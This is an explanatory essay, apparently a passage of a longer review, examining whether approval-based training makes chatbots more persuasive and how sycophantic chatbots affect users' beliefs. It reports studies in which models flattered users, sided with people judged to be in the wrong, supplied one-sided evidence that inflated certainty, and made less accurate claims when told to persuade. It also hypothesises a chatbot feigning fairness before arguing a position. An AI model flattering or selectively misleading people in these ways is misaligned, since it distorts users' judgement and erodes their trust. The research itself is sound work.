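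Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage over experts comes from supplying large amounts of information quickly. The experiment is good evidence that volume or speed is responsible, because the researchers changed them directly without changing the models' training. It's less clear that the claims themselves are responsible, because the limit also reduced the number of words, examples and explanations in each reply, and made people wait longer. A long answer that arrives immediately might impress someone even if she doesn't take in most of the facts.

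The restricted AI still did about as well as coached debaters, and its effect of nearly 10 points was about twice what ordinary people had achieved in the first experiment. So the models still had considerable persuasive skill without their advantage in volume. We can't determine from the 2026 results where they learned it, because the study tested only commercial models that had gone through extensive post-training and included no matching models without it.

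### What could have changed between the two GPT-4o versions

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the company changed between August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in post-training, but that is an inference from the versions' shared name and apparent size. OpenAI could also have trained the newer version on more recent text, which would have given it more facts to use.

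If the change was in post-training, approval signals are only one possible cause. OpenAI could also have rewarded longer explanations, given the model better examples to imitate, or made it less cautious about taking sides. The August version was supposed to argue for a political position, but it averaged fewer than three claims per conversation unless it had instructions to use facts. A model that had only become more willing to make definite statements would probably have made more claims and been more persuasive, and might well have made more mistakes.

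The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy is not the explanation. That update, which added a reward based on users' ratings, came out about a month after the March version. OpenAI released and withdrew the update during the third experiment, which ran from 17 April to 9 May, but the researchers identify the model they tested as the March version. The March version may still have had other training on people's preferences.

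Such training could plausibly have caused the gap. Raters seem to reward length, especially on controversial topics, and a model that learns to write more will usually make more claims. People who read a long, confident answer may not have time to check every claim, so accuracy could fall without lowering the ratings. This would make a model more persuasive without teaching it anything specific about changing minds. The explanation fits the whole pattern of more claims, more persuasion and less accuracy.

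But they would also fit if OpenAI had made the model more talkative for other reasons. An instruction can produce the same pattern without additional training. When the researchers told the March version to use facts and evidence, it made three times as many claims, its effect rose from 11.8 to 15.4 points, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Another possibility is that the newer model was better trained to follow instructions, since the experiments measure how persuasive a model is when told to persuade. The table supports this only weakly. If the newer March version were mainly better at following instructions, we might expect the facts instruction to increase its number of claims by a larger factor than the August version's. Instead, the number tripled for the March version and nearly quadrupled for the August version.

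### Models with and without their developers' training

Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B allows a more controlled comparison than the two versions of GPT-4o, because the study tested the same pre-trained model with two kinds of post-training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on their 100,000 conversations, and the other was Alibaba's own chat version. The researchers' copy moved people 6.26 points, and Alibaba's moved them 8.68. Roughly 1,100 people talked to each, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

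This shows that a developer's post-training can make a model considerably more persuasive than light training to imitate examples does. It doesn't show which part of the post-training is responsible. Developers of chat models usually train them on people's preferences, but they also use much more varied examples than the researchers did. Either could have helped Alibaba's version write more clearly, draw on more of its knowledge or stick to an argument.

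A comparison between Llama and GPT-4o points the other way. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, probably took about as much computing to pre-train as GPT-4o. The researchers gave it only their own fine-tuning, which didn't involve ratings. In the first experiment it moved people 8.70 points, and the August version of GPT-4o moved them 8.43. In the second, the figures were 8.10 and 8.45. These differences could be due to chance, so a model with no direct training on approval persuaded about as well as one of the most widely used commercial chatbots at the time.

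The Llama model may have had some indirect exposure to approval training. The 100,000 conversations came from Ultrachat, a dataset generated with ChatGPT. By imitating them, the model could have picked up habits that ChatGPT had learned from ratings, such as its way of setting out an explanation. Testing a model without this influence would require training it on conversations written by people.

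The result for GPT-3.5 also makes it hard to argue that more post-training steadily makes models more persuasive. GPT-3.5 came out well before GPT-4o and probably took less than a tenth as much computing to pre-train. In the second experiment, it moved people 8.45 points, the same as the August version of GPT-4o. Given the study's general trend for model size, GPT-4o should have been nearly two points ahead. GPT-4o's training may have made it more cautious in political arguments, or the result may partly be chance, since only about 700 people talked to each model.

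### How well each claim fits the results

If approval training is enough to make a model persuasive, models that have had it should clearly outperform models of the same size that haven't. The Qwen comparison fits this prediction, although Alibaba's training included more than ratings. The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o doesn't fit, unless the Llama model gained most of the benefit second-hand from ChatGPT's conversations. The commercial models also vary widely, from about 8.5 points to nearly 12. Since companies commonly use some form of preference training, its presence alone can't explain that range.

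The strong claim helps explain the fall in accuracy, but that fall isn't much evidence that ratings were the cause. If testers mistake convincing answers for correct ones, training should make models both more convincing and less accurate, as happened with the March version of GPT-4o. But instructing a single model to use facts also makes it more convincing and less accurate, and Grok-3 was the least accurate of the four models in the table without being especially persuasive.

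The middle claim, that approval training builds general skills that help with persuasion, predicts a modest advantage over similar models. The gaps of 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.15 points for GPT-4o are about what a supporter might expect, and raters would probably reward a skill like clear, detailed writing. But almost any improvement in a model could produce gaps like these. Evidence that developer training had made models less persuasive would cast serious doubt on the claim, and only the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o hints at that.

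The importance of information to persuasion supports the sceptical claim that approval training teaches a model only to please. Larger models with the same post-training persuade better, presumably in part because they know more, and a length limit removed AI's lead over skilled debaters. The Llama model's results also suggest that pre-training and a little imitation can give a model most of its persuasive skill.

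The March version of GPT-4o shows no sign of the decline in persuasiveness that some sceptics would expect. If its training made it more inclined to give in to objections, the resulting loss was smaller than the gains from other changes. Alibaba's version of Qwen doesn't seem to have become less persuasive either. These results concern the models' ability to persuade, not whether they would have challenged anyone unprompted.

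A sceptic also has to explain the GPT-4o gap by something other than ratings, and OpenAI's silence makes that impossible to check. If ratings taught the model to write longer answers, which then contained more claims, the sceptic would be right that it hadn't learned to change minds, but wrong that approval training had left its persuasiveness unchanged. A length limit like the one in the 2026 experiments could help to separate the effect of length from persuasive skill by showing whether the March version still persuaded better than the August version when it couldn't write more. The 2025 study didn't limit the length of either version's answers.

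## Does a model that agrees with people change what they believe?

In the experiments that compared how persuasive different models are, researchers told each model which side to argue for. In ordinary use nobody gives a chatbot that instruction, and one trained on ratings may often take the user's side. It could still reinforce what people believe, for example by making the shopkeeper surer that the drinks tax is a mistake. Or its friendliness could make her more willing to listen when it does argue for the tax. Researchers have run many more experiments on reinforcement than on this second effect, and at first sight the results conflict.

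### Agreeable chatbots that made people surer

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied 3,285 people who had short political conversations with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used the ordinary version, some a version told to affirm their perspective, and some a version told to question it. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Before and after, everyone rated their agreement with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used a newer model, GPT-5.

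Conversations with the affirming chatbots left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes, while conversations with the questioning chatbots left them with less extreme and less certain ones. The third experiment tested the cause by using two versions of each chatbot, one that supplied facts about the topic and one that only affirmed or disagreed. The rise in extremity and certainty came mainly from one-sided facts, whereas people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. For approval training, this suggests that what earns a reply a good rating may be largely separate from what changes a belief.

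Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at personal quarrels. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

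The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.07 and 1.55 points higher in the imagined conflicts and 1.03 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 points in the real ones.

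One of the imagined-conflict experiments also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply. Neither change made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but what the reply said about their behaviour did.

What a reply leaves out may also affect what people believe. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. They treat this as one possible reason why people became less willing to make amends. The omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

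None of these three experiments had a group that received no advice, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. In the real conflicts, the sycophantic group rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average, and the other group at about 4.2. The sycophantic chatbot may have raised people's opinion of their own conduct, the other chatbot may have lowered it, or both may have happened. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply sided with people who had found the participant at fault, so it probably caused part of the difference there.

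Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one gives a weaker result. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and were no worse at seeing that person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as feeling in the right, but they are close enough to suggest that part of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the chatbot that disagreed.

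### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, shows that these effects can occur even in people who don't care about being told they are right. A person who weighs evidence perfectly well can go wrong if a chatbot selects the evidence to fit what she already suspects.

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks it equally likely that eight in ten or four in ten small shops lose money under a drinks tax, but she happens to mention eight in ten to the chatbot. The chatbot then describes ten shops, chosen to match her figure, of which eight lost money and two didn't. If the true figure is eight in ten rather than four in ten, a shop that lost money is twice as likely to turn up and a shop that didn't is a third as likely. Multiplying these across the ten shops gives odds of 2⁸ × (1/3)², or about 28 to 1, so she becomes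 97% sure that eight in ten shops lose money.

If the true figure is four in ten and the chatbot picks its ten shops at random, about four of them will have lost money. The same calculation gives odds of about 46 to 1 against her guess, and she ends up 98% sure of the right answer. She reasoned correctly from the examples in both cases, but she went wrong in the first because she took a selected sample for a random one. If she had known how the chatbot chose those shops, she would have learned nothing from them.

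If many people share her uncertainty and half of them mention four in ten instead, that half will receive examples that match their guess and become almost certain of it. The group's average belief stays at about 50%, although nearly everyone is now sure of their own guess. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people voice each hypothesis in proportion to how well their evidence supports it, a chatbot that samples from the hypothesis they voice does not change the average probability of any hypothesis.

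They tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct, and received another set of three numbers from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose its numbers.

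| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random, within the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (the ordinary model) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model's results were statistically equivalent to those of the model told to confirm people's guesses. Users of a fifth version, told to make participants feel intelligent, did slightly better, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So the damage came from the choice of examples, not from praise. People who saw random numbers were right to lose confidence, because most of them had started with a guess such as "even numbers going up by two" that then failed. More of them also left before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot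 confirmed), so the 56.8-point fall in their confidence is less certain than it looks.

The puzzle was artificial, and the chatbot was the participants' only source of evidence. The study also doesn't show whether training on ratings made the ordinary model behave this way. Batista and Griffiths list it as one of several possibilities. A model may also treat a stated guess as a request for examples that illustrate it, which would be reasonable in many other conversations.

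### A sycophantic chatbot that drew people's choices together

In a study of about 1,500 American adults, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) found that conversations with an ordinary chatbot did not push people who started on opposite sides further apart. If the chatbot mostly gave people evidence for what they already thought, their views should have moved further apart.

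Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and the stock market, how much tax a household owes, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Many of them involved real money. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to behave like ChatGPT, or to talk with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

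To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the possible choices and had another model identify which ones came up in each conversation. In the ordinary chatbot's conversations, 62% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. On all 30 decisions, the ordinary chatbot also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

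The main result concerns the gap between people who leaned towards a higher number and people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices differ from person to person). The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning low by 0.10, which shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot shrank it by only 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

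Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart. Instead, it drew people measurably closer together on ten decisions. It pushed them apart on only one, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was borderline.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot did this by informing people. Someone who leans towards giving a stranger most of the money has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity, so hearing them from the chatbot adds little. Opposing points are more likely to be new to her, so they can change her choice even if the chatbot raises fewer of them. Two other results from the study fit this account. On decisions with a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot also seemed to move participants more when they had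 initially misunderstood something about the task, although that difference could be chance.

The researchers also considered whether people had recoiled from obvious flattery. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have drawn people together more strongly, but it did the reverse. Effects were also no larger for decisions on which people deliberated longer. The share of supporting arguments in a conversation was the best predictor of how far it drew people together, and flattery was the worst. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers didn't vary flattery and supporting arguments separately, but it agrees with the political experiments, in which facts changed attitudes and validation mostly made the conversation enjoyable.

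### How both sets of results can be true

The effect depends heavily on how one-sided the chatbot is. Across the 30 decisions and both chatbots, each additional percentage point of arguments supporting the user went with a shift of about 0.011 standard deviations towards pushing people apart. If that trend continued in a straight line, chatbots would start to push people apart when roughly 80% of their arguments favoured the user, and a completely one-sided chatbot would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations. The trend may not be linear, but it helps explain the political experiments, where researchers instructed chatbots to take the participant's side. On Conlon and Schwardmann's reading of those experiments, ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes, and versions instructed to agree or disagree shifted them only some of the time.

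The number puzzle is an extreme case of the same thing. When every example fits the participant's guess, nothing in the conversation counts against it. Advice about money is different, because even a sycophantic chatbot tends to mention a risk or drawback.

The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were that their final choice was the best one for them. This certainty rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations after the ordinary chatbot and by more after the sycophantic one, although the sycophantic one reduced errors less. Their participants became surer, as people did in the other experiments, but of a choice that had often moved away from their first leaning.

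Finally, the people in the decision study had weak views. Most had formed a leaning on an unfamiliar problem a minute or two earlier. Someone with a settled opinion on abortion, or a shopkeeper with money at stake, might not be as open to a counter-argument. One of the 30 decisions asked for support for an economic policy, but the policy was hypothetical and was not linked to a political party.

The disagreement about what users want may have a similar explanation. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, and Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic,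 about as much as the average of 54 other models the researchers tested. Users may like a chatbot that mostly takes their side and dislike one that does so blatantly, especially when they want help with a decision. If so, training on their ratings would raise a model's agreement to about today's level and no further, which would keep it below the level at which conversations seem to drive people's views apart.

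### Liking a speaker and believing one

A model can reinforce what people already believe without persuading anyone who disagrees. The claim that approval training produces persuaders therefore needs evidence that pleasing people also helps to move them away from their initial view. Social psychology seems to support this. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research from 1993 in which some flattery and validation helped people persuade others. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) mentions older work on human-computer interaction in which flattery from a computer had effects similar to those of flattery from a person.

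But ingratiation can succeed without changing what someone believes. The shopkeeper could buy a raffle ticket from a charming campaigner for the drinks tax and still oppose the tax.

People can also come to trust a model more without changing their opinions much. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people talked to a model about self-driving cars. When the model agreed with them without flattering them, they trusted it more, but their attitudes were largely the same before and after the conversation.

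### Spoken conversations about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues measured sycophancy and opinion change in the same conversations, which makes theirs the most direct study of whether the two go together. They recruited 616 people, with quotas to match the UK population by sex and political affiliation, and asked them to rate their view of feminism from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Three of the four groups then had spoken conversations with GPT-4o, 452 in all, which lasted about ten minutes on average and could not exceed twelve. They instructed the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, and gave it no position in the third. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

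The researchers didn't instruct the model to persuade anyone, only to keep to its position if it was tenable. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points in that direction, and those who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points the other way. The version with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which a model that only echoed each user's opinion could not have done. The "not far enough" version had a larger effect on people who began by disagreeing with it, so it persuaded people despite their resistance, although they also had further to move.

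The researchers then used another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify every transcript as sycophantic or not. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it reinforced the user's opinion while avoiding real challenge, either by agreeing outright or by softening disagreement until it had no force. On 19 transcripts that the researchers also coded by hand, Gemini's labels matched theirs 92% of the time across all the features coded. Gemini labelled 98% of conversations with the version that had no position as sycophantic, and 87% of conversations with each of the other two versions.

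Sycophancy didn't predict how far people's opinions moved. The estimated difference was −0.05 points on the opinion scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.84). But people in the sycophantic conversations felt that the model was more aligned with them, enjoyed the conversation more, and rated the model 1.70 points more persuasive. If the first result is right, they were wrong that it was more persuasive, and their ratings reflected how the model treated them more than how far their opinions moved.

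The more persuasive version, "not far enough", offered new facts or examples in 98% of its conversations and engaged with the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The "too far" version engaged with the reasons of only 24% of such people, hedged more, and changed the subject more often. Both versions praised people's insight in nearly every conversation, so praise can't explain why the first was more than twice as persuasive. The researchers suggest that the model argued better for the position closer to its own default, though they acknowledge that good arguments for the other side may be scarcer, or that people may have been reluctant to voice unpopular opinions.

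The finding that sycophancy made no difference is less certain than the headline suggests, because nearly every conversation was sycophantic and the comparison depends on perhaps 40 that weren't. The uncertainty range is about −0.54 to +0.44 points, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the whole shift that the "too far" version produced.

The direction of the scale may be a further problem. The main analysis predicts where people end up between "not far enough" and "too far". If the sycophancy analysis does the same, it could miss a real effect. Suppose sycophancy helped the model move people an extra 0.3 points towards its own side. The effect would be −0.3 for one version and +0.3 for the other, so the average would be close to zero. Measuring movement towards the model's position would avoid this.

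The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy, which arose from how GPT-4o responded to each person. If GPT-4o softened its disagreement most with the people who argued back hardest, its sycophantic conversations would include more people who were difficult to persuade, which would hide any benefit of rapport. The study covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. It is reasonable evidence against the idea that flattery accounts for most of the persuasion, but weak evidence against the idea that it helps a little.

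### Could rapport help by keeping people talking or lowering their guard?

Approval training could still make a chatbot more persuasive indirectly, because people may return to a chatbot that makes them feel good and give it more chances to influence them. If a friendly chatbot moved the shopkeeper 3 points per conversation and a blunt one moved her 5, two conversations with the friendly one would move her more than one with the blunt one, as long as the effects added up. Experiments with a single conversation of fixed length, such as the one on feminism, can't detect this advantage.

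There is fair evidence that people return to chatbots that agree with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Their most distinctive reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that involve AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to be longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. That is a correlation, and longer conversations also give a chatbot more opportunities to endorse a delusion.

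The best evidence on whether returning to a chatbot leads to belief change comes from another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies. They assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or to join a control group without a chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, and the difference grew over time. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. But their certainty in their own perspective was no higher than in the neutral group, and it stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People may take an agreeable chatbot's advice without changing their minds, since it often advises them to do what they already wanted to do.

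The chatbot also didn't remember earlier conversations, and the researchers scheduled the sessions, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people could talk as much as they liked to a chatbot that remembered them.

The idea that rapport lowers people's guard has some support too. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on whether people thought they were reading a human or an AI, those who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more by its sycophantic replies. Frantzi and colleagues also cite a study in which a model persuaded people more when its values matched theirs, and sometimes pushed them the other way when they didn't. A chatbot could exploit this by agreeing with the shopkeeper on several subjects to seem fair, and only then arguing for the tax.

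None of these experiments tests that sequence. The closest is Cheng and colleagues' comparison of warm and neutral replies, because in half of its conditions the reply told participants that they were in the wrong. If warmth lowered people's guard, those who got a warm reply saying this should have become less convinced that they were right than those who got a neutral one, but the researchers found no such difference. However, each condition had only about 200 people, who imagined someone else's quarrel and read a single message. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months may have more influence than a friendly tone in one reply.

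## Do people's ratings show which messages changed their minds?

In the spoken conversations about feminism, people rated the model as more persuasive when it was sycophantic, although their opinions moved no further. If people always judged persuasion that badly, training on their ratings would teach a model very little about changing minds. But if people give even slightly higher ratings to the messages that move them, a developer who trains on millions of ratings is also training for persuasion, though slowly. Campaigns often choose between draft messages by asking people how convincing they are, so researchers in advertising and public health have argued for years about the link between these ratings, which they call perceived persuasiveness, and how far a message actually moves people.

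### Comparing people and comparing messages

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They adjusted the figure upward to correct for imprecise questionnaires. They took the result as evidence that campaigns are right to ask people what they think of a message.

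The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objects that correlations like this one compare people, but a campaign choosing a message needs to compare messages. In an invented example, three people read leaflet A in favour of a drinks tax and three others read leaflet B.

| Leaflet | Ratings out of 10 | Points each reader moved towards the tax | Average rating | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
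| A | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 5, 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 8, 6, 4 | 10, 7, 4 | 6 | 7 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between a leaflet's rating and how much it changed the reader's mind is 0.77. But a campaign that chose the leaflet with the higher rating would print A, which changed readers' minds less.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reveal more about the reader than about the message. A smoker who has set a date to quit tends to find an anti-smoking advert convincing, and is also more likely to have quit six months later, even if the advert did nothing. In several studies he cites, non-smokers rated anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers did, and people who had received the HPV vaccine had a higher opinion of messages promoting it than people who hadn't.

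Preference models mostly avoid this problem because they learn from one rater's choice between two replies. If both replies argue for the tax, her existing sympathy for it improves her opinion of both and largely cancels out. The relevant correlation for training is therefore the one across messages, and the evidence for it is much weaker. In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages and found that the one people rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58% of cases, which wasn't reliably better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05, or practically zero.

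Noise in the experiments may explain part of this. If two messages have almost the same effect, a small trial will often identify the wrong one as better, and then even a correct rating will be counted as wrong. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that the differences between versions of a message are small and highly variable, so such mistakes are probably common. The true figure could be somewhat above 58%, but with only 151 pairs it could also be 50%.

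Other researchers defend ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two sets of responses, from 202 and 204 people, to messages that used fear, and the data fitted ratings leading to persuasion better than the reverse. But this finding is also about differences between people, and it doesn't establish that ratings put messages in the right order. A randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, offers a stronger reply. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that adverts against vaping that the trial's participants found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This answers O'Keefe only to the extent that it compares adverts rather than people,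 because someone already wary of vaping might rate any such advert highly and also be less likely to start.

Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly avoid relying on ratings. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured attitudes directly because people can think better of a message without changing their attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ratings may exaggerate how persuasive messages are, since people may say what seems polite or guess at how they would react. Exaggeration alone wouldn't harm training, because if every reply's rating were 20% too high, the same replies would still get the highest ratings.

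### How well campaign professionals predict persuasion

Companies often pay raters to judge replies to messages that other people wrote. These ratings don't show whether a reply changed the rater's own mind. If raters consider persuasion at all, they are guessing whether the reply would persuade someone else.

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were better than the public at guessing which messages persuade. The test covered 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, and the professionals did no better than laypeople (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

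Experience may help so little because persuasive messages don't have much in common. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that left-leaning American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. The data included every experiment run through one testing company, so campaigns couldn't pass on only their successes. Features such as an advert's tone, speaker, emotional appeal and use of facts explained very little of the difference between strong and weak adverts, and features that predicted success in 2018 didn't do so in similar races in 2020.

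*Politicizing mask-wearing* is more encouraging. In that study, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would promote mask-wearing among Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the actual effects but overestimated them, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. I would give this result less weight because it covers only seven messages rather than 172, but it suggests that people's guesses are sometimes informative.

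### What a weak signal is worth in training

Suppose that replies differ in how far they move people and in the average rating they earn, that both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them across replies is ρ. The chance that the better-rated of two replies is also the more persuasive one is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula follows from plotting the difference between two replies' ratings on one axis and the difference between their effects on the other. The higher-rated reply also has the larger effect when both differences have the same sign, which happens in two opposite quarters of the plot. With no correlation, the cloud of points is round and those quarters contain half the points. A positive correlation ρ stretches the cloud towards them. Rescaling the plot until the cloud is round again widens each of these quarters from a right angle to an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ).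 Dividing the sum of the two angles by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula. O'Keefe's 58% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25.

Now suppose a developer generates 12 replies and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chosen reply will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean in rating, but only 1.63ρ standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness.

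| Correlation ρ | Chance of picking the more persuasive of two | Gain in persuasiveness from the best of 12, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 47% | −0.16 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.63 |

At a ρ of 0.25, choosing replies by their ratings gains a quarter as much persuasiveness as choosing them with a perfect signal. Generating more replies is a poor way to close the gap, because the developer would have to choose from more than ten billion to gain the 1.63 standard deviations that a perfect signal gains from 12. Training can go further because it changes which replies the model tends to produce. In the idealised version of RLHF, which reweights replies according to their scores, raising the average rating by one standard deviation raises average persuasiveness by ρ standard deviations. Training that raised ratings four times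 as much as the best-of-12 method would match choosing the best of 12 with a perfect signal, if the correlation held over that range. It might not, because the replies with the very highest ratings may be rated highly because they are flattering or long.

How far this shifts opinion depends on how much replies differ in their effect. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that in the 2018 races, the average political advert shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across adverts. Choosing the best of 12 adverts by ratings with a ρ of 0.25 would raise the effect to about 2.9 points, and a perfect signal would raise it to 4.7. In the 2020 presidential race, where the average was 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.3, the same choices would give about 0.9 and 1.3 points.

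The figure of 12 replies comes from the 2025 UK study. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model trained on belief change scored highest. This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive and commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive. The researchers suggest that commercial models may give more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. If ratings correlated half as strongly with persuasiveness as the reward model's scores did, choosing replies by rating would have gained roughly 1.2 points on the open models. Nobody has measured either correlation for chatbot replies.

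Jones and Bergen expect that developers could quickly make a model more persuasive using easily collected feedback, such as clicks, users' sentiment and agreement during a conversation. The arithmetic supports this only for feedback with a reasonably high ρ, and each kind of feedback would have its own ρ. They also cite research in which AI judges' verdicts on persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's, which would make feedback even easier to collect. But an AI judge that agrees with human ratings would repeat the mistakes in those ratings.

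### Why ratings may mislead most about opponents

If people give lower ratings to the replies that change their minds, ρ is negative, and training on their ratings makes a model less persuasive. This is most likely with people who start out opposed, since a reply has to contradict them to persuade them.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. Its participants talked to a model that either favoured or criticised the topic under discussion. They gave higher persuasiveness ratings to a model that shared their view. The correlation between a participant's opinion and the rating was 0.27 for the favourable model and −0.25 for the critical one. But participants changed their opinions more after talking to a model that opposed their view.

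Part of this is unavoidable, because someone who already agrees with a model has little room to move towards it. The second shift was also small (r = 0.10), and its published uncertainty range includes zero, which is inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.001. The result comes from comparing a model that agrees with one that disagrees. Among replies that all argue against a person, she may still rate highest the one that moves her most.

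Both can be true in the small model used earlier to compare approval and persuasion. There, a reply's rating is q − c·d and the belief change is s·q·d, where q is the reply's quality, d is its distance from the user's view, c is 0.05 and s is 0.02. Two replies argue for the drinks tax from 40 points away, with qualities of 5 and 7. The shopkeeper rates them 3 and 5, and they move her 4.0 and 5.6 points, so the reply she rates higher is also the more persuasive one. A third reply has a quality of 6 but softens its case until it is 10 points from her view. She rates it 5.5, the highest of the three, but it moves her only 1.2 points.

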